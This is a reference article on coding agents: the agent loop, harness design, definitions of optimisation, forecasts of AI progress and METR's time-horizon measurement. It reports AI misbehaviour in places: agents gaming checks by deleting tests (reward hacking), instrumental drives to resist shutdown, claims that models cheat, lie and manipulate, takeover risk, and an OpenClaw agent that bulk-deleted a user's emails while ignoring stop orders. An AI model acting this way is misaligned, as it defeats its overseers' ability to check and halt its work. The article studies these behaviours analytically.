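# How far AI coding agents can act on their own, and how they compare with a general optimiser

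## What a coding agent is, and what a general optimiser would be

A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a terminal, a file editor and a web browser, to complete a goal a person gives it. The language model is the same kind of program that powers chatbots. It takes in text and produces a continuation, piece by piece. In a coding agent, some of the text it produces consists of commands, which a second program carries out. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples.

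Earlier programming assistants completed a line or a block of code while a programmer typed. A coding agent can take a bug report, work for hours, and return a finished change. These products spread quickly after the first half of 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for traces left by such agents. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted one by February 2026.

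A general optimiser is a hypothetical system that steers the world towards a chosen outcome in any domain, over long periods and despite obstacles. Writers on AI risk were reasoning about such systems in the 2000s, when no existing program looked much like one. A coding agent resembles one in some ways, since it takes a goal in plain words and picks its own steps. People disagree about how far the resemblance goes, partly because "autonomous" and "optimiser" each have several meanings.

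### The agent loop

Suppose a developer types, "The date-parsing test fails. Repair it." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's Codex does next, and other coding agents work in much the same way.

1. A program around the model, the harness, assembles a prompt. It contains a list of the available tools, the rules on which files the agent may change and whether it may use the network, the current folder, and the developer's request.
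2. The model processes the prompt and outputs either a message to the developer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the test and show the error.
3. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the command. Depending on its settings, it may ask the developer for permission first.
4. The harness adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model.
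5. The cycle repeats (open the file, change a line, run the test again) until the model outputs a message with no tool request in it. Control then returns to the developer.

Bolin calls everything from the developer's message to the agent's final reply one turn. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and its main product is usually the changed files, with the final reply as a notice that the work is over.

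In Codex, each request to the model is independent of earlier ones, so the harness sends the entire history every time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models use to process text), the history is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the harness has sent about 5 million in total, because the sum 1 + 2 + … + 100 is 5,050. The amount sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains that the provider avoids most of the computation this would require by reusing earlier work whenever a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. This reuse is largely why long runs are affordable.

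The model's output ends the loop. None of the five steps checks that the date parser now works, so the final message may report a repair that failed. The message may also be a question, in which case the agent waits for an answer.

### What the harness adds

Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process in one request, and a long run will fill it. Codex handles this by compaction. Once the history passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a much shorter substitute and the loop continues. In an early version, the user had to trigger compaction by hand and the model wrote a plain summary. Bolin reports that compaction now happens automatically. It can lose details, such as the developer's request to keep the old date format, and a lost detail can no longer influence the model unless it is also in a file that the agent opens again.

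Files are therefore the second kind of memory. Many projects keep a guidance file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that holds the project's conventions and commands. The harness loads it at the start of each conversation. For work too large for one context window, agents also keep notes for later sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. According to *TL;DR*, a public summary of that post, a first session writes a script that sets up the working environment, starts a progress log and saves an initial version of the code. Later sessions can then continue from those files.

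A harness can also run several agents. The main agent can make a tool call that starts a second loop with its own empty context window, and only the result comes back, which keeps the main history short. Other harnesses give agents different roles. In a post on harness design for long-running applications, Anthropic described an experiment in which one agent broke a product description into a list of tasks and another built the features one at a time. The company later used three agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, that produced complete web applications in sessions of several hours. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a second-hand summary of this work, explains that the evaluator is separate because agents that grade their own output tend to be over-confident, above all in matters of taste such as visual design.

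The last common addition is an outer loop. A script starts the agent, waits for it to finish, runs a check such as the project's test suite, and starts the agent again with the same goal if the check fails. Programmers call one version the "Ralph Wiggum" method, after the character in *The Simpsons*. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that an evening, a short script and one data file are enough to build a working long-running agent, and that most of what Google and Anthropic sell on top is recovery from failures, security and monitoring. In an outer loop, the check determines when work stops, rather than the model's closing message. The method is only as reliable as the check, which an agent can sometimes pass without doing the job (reward hacking).

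All this makes it hard to say what "the model" can do by itself, because a measured result for a coding agent is always for a model and a harness together, at one date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early as the context window filled. Engineers added a step that cleared the context and started fresh, then had to reconsider that step when they ran the same harness with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

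### Optimisation as hitting a small target

The word "optimiser" has at least two careful definitions in this literature. The older one comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from the thought that a powerful mind brings about outcomes that rank high in its preferences and that would hardly ever come about by chance. To measure this one needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them, or of giving each a probability in the absence of any optimisation. Then:

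optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If 1,024 outcomes are equally likely, a process that reaches the single best one has hit a target of size 1/1,024, which is 10 bits because 1,024 is 2^10. Reaching any of the best four is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the target, so a one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome is about 40.

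The measure can separate human help from the agent's own contribution. Suppose 1,024 one-line edits look equally plausible as repairs for the date parser, and exactly one works. An agent that finds it unaided supplies 10 bits. If the developer mentions that the fault is in the time-zone code, where only 32 of the candidates lie, she supplies 5 bits and the agent supplies the other 5, although the test passes in both cases.

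One problem with the number is that it depends on the space of outcomes one starts from. If every possible string of characters counts as a candidate edit, the same repair is worth hundreds of bits. Another problem is that it ignores effort. One reader objected under the post that the formula leaves out the number of trials, so an agent that tries all 1,024 edits in an outer loop scores the same as one that goes straight to the fault. Another asked what separates intelligence from wealth or power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimisation in some arbitrary domain. His own definition, at the end of the post, is "efficient cross-domain optimization". He also concedes that nobody can calculate the figure for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal standard to reason with. We therefore can't expect a score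 in bits for a coding agent, but under his definition a *general* optimiser must be able to hit small targets in many different fields with a reasonable use of resources.

### Optimisation as recovery from disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at how a process behaves as it runs, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable its outcome is. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with a wrong number while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer. A team building a house from a blueprint also qualifies, because the team will replace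 a wall that someone removes. Moving billiard balls do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

The definition fits the failing test quite well. The system is the model, the harness, the computer and the code. The target states are all versions of the code in which dates parse correctly and everything else still works. There are many of these, because a bug can usually be fixed in more than one way. The starting states are all the broken versions that the agent would manage to fix. An example of a disturbance is a colleague reverting the file halfway through the run. When the agent next runs the test, it fails again, the error goes into the prompt, and the model outputs the edit again. Feedback from the tools guides the agent towards a target state, as the slope of the function guides the square-root program towards its answer.

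The process reaches its target only from states inside its basin of attraction. If the harness crashes and nothing restarts it, the process stops where it is. It also stops if the model outputs a confident closing message while the test still fails, though an outer loop with a sound check would add those cases to the basin. More subtly, the agent might delete the test. The check then reports no failure, but the code is outside the set of states the developer intended.

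Flint's essay offers three ways to describe such a system. Robustness is the range and size of the disturbances it can absorb. Duality is how cleanly the optimiser can be separated from what it optimises. In highly dualistic systems, the optimiser is often fragile even when the whole system copes well with changes to what is being optimised. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target while leaving it just as capable. Coding agents are extremely retargetable, since one new sentence in the prompt can change their target. They are also dualistic. An agent can rewrite a scrambled source file, but its run ends if the password for the model's server expires.

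Flint's definition applies to the whole system, including any developer who watches the agent and corrects it. An agent with an attentive engineer will recover from nearly anything, because the engineer would have recovered without the agent. To learn about the agent itself, one has to remove the engineer and see how well the agent still recovers.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies in pursuing their goals unless their designers counteract them. The systems will improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrates the reasoning with chess. A machine that has been switched off plays no chess, so a machine with the goal of playing well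 has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death, if it has some ability to work out what would prevent it from reaching its goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. He objects to calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. His example is filing a tax return, which people do for instrumental reasons without having a drive to do it.

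Bostrom qualifies his argument in ways that matter for any comparison with present systems. The argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that can rely on expert advice gains little from better reasoning, and one that lacks the technology to use resources efficiently may not benefit from gathering them. An agent also has to recognise that a subgoal would help before it can act on it, which Bostrom expects to become more likely as intelligence rises. A coding agent making a twenty-minute repair with a developer on hand to answer questions meets few of these conditions, but one running for several days with wide permissions meets more. Ordinary behaviour on short tasks is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about what the same model would do on long ones.

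### Five tests

From these sources one can list what a general optimiser would show and a lesser system might not, though the arrangement of the list is this reference's own.

| Test | What a general optimiser would show | Where the test comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | It completes tasks of many dependent steps, up to projects that take people months | Bostrom's goals that reach into the future |
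| Reliability | It succeeds in nearly every attempt, from many starting points, without human help | Flint's broad basin of attraction |
| Judgement | It does well where only people can assess success, or only after a long delay | Yudkowsky's ranking of outcomes, which need not be one that a program can compute |
| Breadth | It is as capable in other fields as in software | Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" |
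| Persistence | It keeps to the assigned goal through a long run and finds ways round obstacles | Flint's disturbances; Bostrom's unchanged final goals |

A system can do very well on some of these tests and fail the rest. A thermostat can reliably hold a room at 20 degrees for thirty years as the weather changes, but it does nothing else. A chess program finds excellent moves, but only within one game. So a very strong result on length is little evidence of judgement or breadth. The tests also have no pass mark. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, from a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley to a robot that carries the ball there over a barrier. No human professional would fully satisfy all five tests.

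The table has no separate row for Omohundro's and Bostrom's subgoals because they are a predicted consequence of strong optimisation, and a system might steer well without showing them. If an agent evaded a shutdown or took extra computing power to finish its task, that would count as evidence in the persistence row, even if the behaviour was unwelcome.

### Three lengths of time

Claims about how long an agent "can work" mix up three quantities that can differ by a factor of ten or more. The first is the length of the task, measured as the working time a skilled person would need. The second is how long the agent runs. The third is how long it runs between interventions, meaning human corrections, answers or takeovers.

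Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a shop's payment records from one database to another, which would take an experienced engineer about 12 hours. The agent finishes in 3 hours. At minute 40 it stops to ask which currency format to keep. At minute 90 the developer notices that it is copying test data and corrects it, and at minute 150 she supplies a missing password. The agent therefore works without help for stretches of 40, 50, 60 and 30 minutes, or 45 on average. She could accurately report that it did a 12-hour task, that it worked for 3 hours, or that it worked without help for an average of 45 minutes at a time. If she had gone to bed after giving the instruction, the agent would have stopped at minute 40 and waited until morning, and a log that counted the wait as work would show a nine-hour run.

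The three quantities also depend on different things. Task length is a property of the work and means little for an agent unless it is paired with a success rate, as the research group METR does with its time horizon. Running time depends on the speed of the model and on the harness. An outer loop that keeps retrying a fix that won't work can run all weekend on a task that would take a person ten minutes. The time between interventions depends partly on the agent's ability and partly on how much the developer allows. Robbes and colleagues note in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) that a developer can permit a tool outright, approve each use of it, or forbid it. A developer who switches from approving each command to approving everything in advance will immediately see far longer unattended runs, even though the model is the same and makes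 the same mistakes.

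## Three views of how close coding agents are to a general optimiser

People who have studied the same coding agents have reached three different conclusions. Some think the agents are already fairly close to a general optimiser and quickly getting closer. Others think they are strong on well-specified tasks with a checkable result and much weaker elsewhere. A third group thinks it is a mistake to look at a single agent, either because people, companies and harnesses do most of the steering or because the agents behave too inconsistently to be steering towards anything. Few of these writers use the word "optimiser". They mostly argue about jobs, research or the loss of human control, so their claims need some interpretation before they can be related to the five tests.

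### First view: agents are close, and the gap is closing

The case has four premises:

1. Most economic activity passes through computers.
2. An agent that can write and run code can operate a computer, so skill at code is skill at acting in most of the economy.
3. The length of task that agents can complete is growing exponentially.
4. AI research is itself computer work, so better agents will speed up the arrival of still better ones.

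The conclusion is that agents will soon be able to pursue long goals in almost any field, perhaps within a year or two.

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist with no coding experience, argues for the first two premises in Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding*. He spent two weeks giving Claude Code his own chores. It drafted his tax filing from bank statements and invoices, and he reports that it got everything right. To book theatre tickets, it read his calendar, checked the theatre's website and picked a date that suited him. It also built tools that he expects will save his team about half a day each week. All of these jobs happen through software, though few people would call them programming. Hashim concludes that the useful question about a task is whether a person could do it on a computer.

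Companies that build coding agents use the same reasoning. When OpenAI launched an app for Codex in February 2026, it wrote that "everything is controlled by code" and that skill at code makes an agent more capable in all technical and knowledge work. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools, quotes the passage and calls Codex a general agent harness disguised as a tool for programmers. In January 2026, Anthropic had released Cowork, a product related to Claude Code but meant for office work other than programming.

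Hashim's list is good evidence that the agent can take on many kinds of task, but weaker evidence that it does them well. The chores were fairly short, he could check most of the results himself, and he compares the agent to someone smart on their first day at work. The second premise also blurs the difference between being able to act in a field and being good at it. An agent with a browser can open a brokerage account as easily as an economist can, but that doesn't show it would choose good investments. The argument therefore also depends on OpenAI's claim that competence at code brings competence elsewhere, which only tests in other fields can settle.

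A forecast that looked too low within weeks bears on the third premise. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median guess that by the end of the year the best agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The leading model at that point, Claude Opus 4.5, managed about five hours on this measure, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 in February. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She put little weight on the exact figure of 12, which had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the model's results on METR's 19 longest software tasks, 14 of which it had solved at least some of the time, though only four of them reliably. She also gave more weight to the fact that agents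 had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would each take one person many weeks or months.

Cotra also explains why 100 hours might be nearly enough. Several people can't share a one-hour debugging task, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and teams nearly always divide projects of several person-years. If most long projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks, then agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would work full-time as managers, dividing up the goal, while others carried out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs a view of the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could keep far more thorough records than human teams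 do.

In the same post she gave a 10% chance that AI systems would do all of AI research, ideas included, by the end of 2026. She kept the figure that low because they still seemed worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity.

The fourth premise supports the most dramatic forecasts. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such a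 system would pass the tests of judgement and breadth, so this is close to a forecast of a general optimiser.

Their biggest single source was a METR report from earlier that month. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and then extrapolate in several ways:

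- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", which is roughly the skill of picking promising ideas and experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, has a median of February 2027. The date moves later when the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

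The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they lean heavily on recent data from one company. The group's forecasting record is also mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their August 2026 model erred toward slower progress, since even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. After METR's report, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and another report could move it back. Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who also expects rapid progress, quotes Lifland's change of mind and puts the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting.

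The group has doubts about the third premise too. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. It is unclear what time horizon an AI would need before a company preferred it to all its human software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Paul Christiano reaches similar conclusions, partly by analogy with mathematics. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI brought more advances in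 mathematics during October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asks what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He grants that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power. Mathematics is also a favourable case because a program can check a formal proof. If this explains the surge, the effect in machine learning would probably be smaller.

Unlike most of these forecasters, Christiano makes claims about persistence as well as skill. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and people can no longer stop them. He told Patel that the risk over the next year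 looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a single figure, but Christiano's wording suggests an order of magnitude. He also says that there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to base an estimate on, so any number is a subjective opinion.

Such opinions differ even among people who agree on a great deal. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert, and Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects that within a year AIs will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games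 store, and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Someone can therefore consistently expect fast gains in breadth and still put full automation more than a decade away.

### Second view: agents are strong where success is checkable

This case starts from how anyone knows what agents can do:

1. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark, and companies train agents largely on tasks of the same kind.
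2. Most real work has no such mark. The goal is vague, some of the context is in people's heads, and success depends on how others respond.
3. Where companies have published data on real work, agents do far worse than the benchmarks suggest.

Rapid improvement on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how close agents are to a general optimiser. An agent could complete clearly specified, month-long software tasks and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing.

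The technology writer Ramez Naam made this case in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026. Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks requires scoring each attempt mechanically as a pass or fail, which excludes messy tasks, even within computer science. Naam does not accuse METR or the AI Futures Project of bad work. Since September, OpenAI and then Google have published figures on the tasks agents do inside the two companies. Naam calculates that agents there succeed 80% of the time on tasks measured in minutes, whereas the benchmark trends imply that they should do so on tasks measured in several hours.

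Whether this gap is growing matters more than its size. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 28 months. That would delay the first view's conclusion without refuting it. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap widened between June and October 2026, because the task lengths measured in real work grew much more slowly than the trends implied. If that continues, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to when agents will be able to do long real-world tasks.

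Naam's objections to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic are weaker. He objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

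Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, think the structure of work limits what AI can automate. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they describe much knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. Suppose a shop wants fewer customers to abandon their purchases. Someone has to work out whether the trouble is the price, the payment page or the delivery time (deciding), write a new payment page (executing), then put it into service, deal with complaints and answer for the result (delivering). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that better models alone will not be enough to automate the outer two. They use software as their test case because AI is most capable there and few regulations limit its use. They regard the headlines about AI-driven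 mass layoffs in software as mostly "AI washing", including the case of the payments company Block, which cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026.

However, employment is only loosely connected to the five tests. A company might keep its engineers because customers want a person to hold responsible, even if an agent would make equally good decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against agents being close to a general optimiser only if the deciding layer is hard to automate because agents lack judgement. If the obstacles are legal or social, agents could pass the judgement test and still not be allowed to act on their judgement.

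Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, is often cited on this side, but his position has moved. In October 2025, when Patel asked him about the bottlenecks for agents, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, 2025). By December he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand, with some autocompletion, to leaving about 80% of it to agents. In remarks reproduced in *Claude Code #4*, he calls this easily the biggest change to how he programs in about two decades, but says that the excitement about "agent swarms" is too much for now and that the models still make mistakes. These statements are mainly about reliability, and they predate the stronger models of mid-2026. They also show that a sceptic's working habits can change quickly even while reliability problems persist.

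The first two views agree on much of what agents can do now. Cotra separates extremely well-specified software tasks, where she thinks agents already handle more than 100 hours of human work, from the looser tasks in METR's suite, where they handled about 12 hours. The two views disagree about how fast agents will become able to do looser tasks. Companies can often make a vague goal checkable by writing a detailed specification, adding tests, or training another model to grade the results. Someone who expects rapid progress would see this as a way to bring one field after another within agents' reach. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that writing a good specification is most of the deciding layer, so whoever writes it still does the hard part. That answer becomes much weaker once agents can write good specifications from a vague request.

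### Third view: a single agent is the wrong place to look

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out this view most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed looking at how people produce AI systems and what they use them for, whereas earlier writers had usually pictured advanced AI as one mind pursuing one goal. In his account, research and development produces systems that provide services, such as translating a document or designing a component, each with a limited job and limited resources. As development continues, the services cover more tasks, and eventually nearly all of them. He called this comprehensive AI services.

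One of those services is developing new services, so AI can speed up AI research, as in the first view's fourth premise, without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler concludes that a society could have superintelligent abilities in every field without building a superintelligent agent. Agents would be one product among many, and people could choose the goals and pick among the options that the services offered. He claims only that general ability does not require a unified optimiser, not that one is impossible. His argument is compatible with very fast progress, so someone could accept both the AI Futures Project's dates and Drexler's picture of what will arrive.

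Coding agents fit the model in several ways. An agent normally has no goal that extends past its task, so Bostrom's argument that agents will try to preserve themselves barely applies to it. Harnesses already divide work among planners, coders and evaluators. Karpathy, in a post that Willison quotes, describes "Claws", personal assistants named after the program OpenClaw, as a new layer on top of agents that takes scheduling, coordination and "a kind of persistence" further. If that description is right, some of an agent's apparent steadiness comes from the software around it. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, claims in *Macro trends in the tech industry* (2026) that a cheap model with a good harness will outperform an expensive one with a bad harness. It offers this as advice to managers, without measurements, so the claim is weak evidence of how much the harness matters.

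A serious objection to contrasting Drexler's model with an optimiser is that, under Flint's definition, a set of limited services that together reliably steers the world towards one outcome is itself an optimiser, even if none of the parts has a large goal. Cotra's manager and worker agents would be such a set. Drexler's model differs in that people choose the goals and review the important steps, and each review takes time. Claws are sold on features that involve less supervision, such as running on a schedule and taking instructions from a phone. Since 2019, it has also become possible for one general model to fill every role in a harness. A planner and an evaluator may therefore share blind spots, and having many services provides less of a check than it would if they came from different models.

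The other argument for this view is about consistency. We can say that a system steers towards an outcome only if we can use that outcome to predict its behaviour across different wordings, chance variations and interruptions. If such small changes lead an agent to different ends, its behaviour has no single target, and its failures are more like accidents than the pursuit of a rival goal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made a similar argument in a 2023 essay on what he called the "hot mess" theory of AI misalignment.

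An episode from February 2026 shows both the appeal of this argument and a difficulty with it. Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails she might archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the shortening of the history described earlier, and she reports that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and carried on through several messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to halt it. The agent plainly did not hold one goal over the whole run. After the compaction, though, it worked steadily through the inbox, and one of its commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. An agent can therefore be inconsistent over hours and still pursue the wrong target for long enough to do damage.

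### What each view predicts

None of these writers framed their case around the five tests, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Test | Agents are close, and closing | Agents are strong where success is checkable | A single agent is the wrong place to look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Task length keeps growing exponentially, and agents manage very long projects by dividing them | Long tasks succeed when the specification is precise, while the lengths in ordinary work stay short and grow slowly | Long projects succeed through division of labour, and each run stays limited |
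| Reliability | Each generation of models needs much less human help | Agents keep needing frequent help in ordinary work, even after they master the benchmarks | Success depends heavily on the harness and the people around it, and repeated runs give different results |
| Judgement | Agents match the best researchers at choosing what to work on, perhaps in 2027 | People go on deciding what to do and whether the result is good | People and institutions supply the judgement by choosing among options |
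| Breadth | Skill at code carries over to most computer work | Skill carries over mainly to fields where results are easy to check | Many services together cover most fields, with no need for one agent that does |
| Persistence | Agents hold goals over longer runs and get round obstacles, including human ones | Agents stall, or pass the check without doing the job | Agents stop when the task ends, or lose the goal on the way |

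The strongest evidence against the first view would be a year or two in which new models kept setting benchmark records but the tasks they finished without help in ordinary company work hardly got longer. The AI Futures Project's central forecast is especially easy to test. It will have failed if the leading laboratories still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, provided nobody has slowed development.

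Sustained success at work that no program can grade would count against the views of Naam and of Narayanan and Kapoor. Suppose agents received only a vague brief, chose their own research questions for several months without human correction, and produced work that independent specialists rated as highly as that of good human teams. If this happened repeatedly in several fields, it would be hard to maintain that the need for checkable results limits what agents can do.

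Drexler's model and the argument from inconsistency would both be hard to defend if a single agent, in a simple harness and with nobody directing it, pursued one goal for weeks. The agent would have to resume that goal after its operators restarted it, reworded its instructions or took away its tools. Both positions would be even harder to defend if the agent kept pursuing the goal after its assigned task had ended.

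## How long a task agents can complete: METR's time horizon

The forecasts of rapid progress rely more on METR's "time horizons" than on any other series of measurements. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, publishes them for many of the leading models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete roughly half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

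Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what scores on existing benchmarks meant in the real world. A score of 70% on programming puzzles is hard to interpret, but most people have some idea what a competent colleague can do in an afternoon. The choice of time also reflects the view, given in METR's (2025) summary under the same title, that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. If so, longer tasks should be harder for agents in a fairly regular way, and METR did find that the time human experts took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

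### From human working times to a success curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228: 66 very short software tasks, 157 software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Each task comes with precise instructions and a program that scores the result.

A task also has to be a single, connected piece of work, like Cotra's one-hour debugging task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

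METR usually measures a task's length by paying professionals to do it and timing them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, METR records four. If nobody attempted or completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

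METR then tries the model on a small practice set, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures that the set-up caused. Next, it launches six independent runs per task on the main set, with limits on time and tokens, though a METR analysis from March 2026 gives eight as the typical number. Afterwards, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking. Several people review the flagged runs and change the score where necessary.

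The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope, which determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b). METR writes the same equation with natural logarithms, so its slope, β, equals b divided by ln 2.

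For each model, METR chooses the values of h and b that make the recorded results most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that are variants of one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit on many random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs.

The horizon is a task length, not a running time. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

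An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even when that length matches its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outer loops described earlier, which restart an agent until a check passes, could therefore raise GPT-5's success rate on these tasks from about half to about two-thirds, given a sound check and enough attempts. It would still fail the remaining third however often it tried, because a good part of its unreliability came from inability rather than chance.

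### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model that Anthropic released in November 2025, show how the curve works. On the original suite, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, and these two numbers determine the whole curve.

1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log₂(289/27) must equal ln 4. The logarithm is 3.42 and ln 4 is 1.386, which gives b of about 0.41.
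2. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds by exp(−0.41), or about two-thirds.
3. A 16-hour task is 960 minutes, which is 1.73 doublings above 289. The formula gives a 33% chance of success.
4. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1. Since ln 99 is 4.60, the task must be about 11.3 doublings shorter than 289 minutes. The 99% horizon is about 7 seconds.

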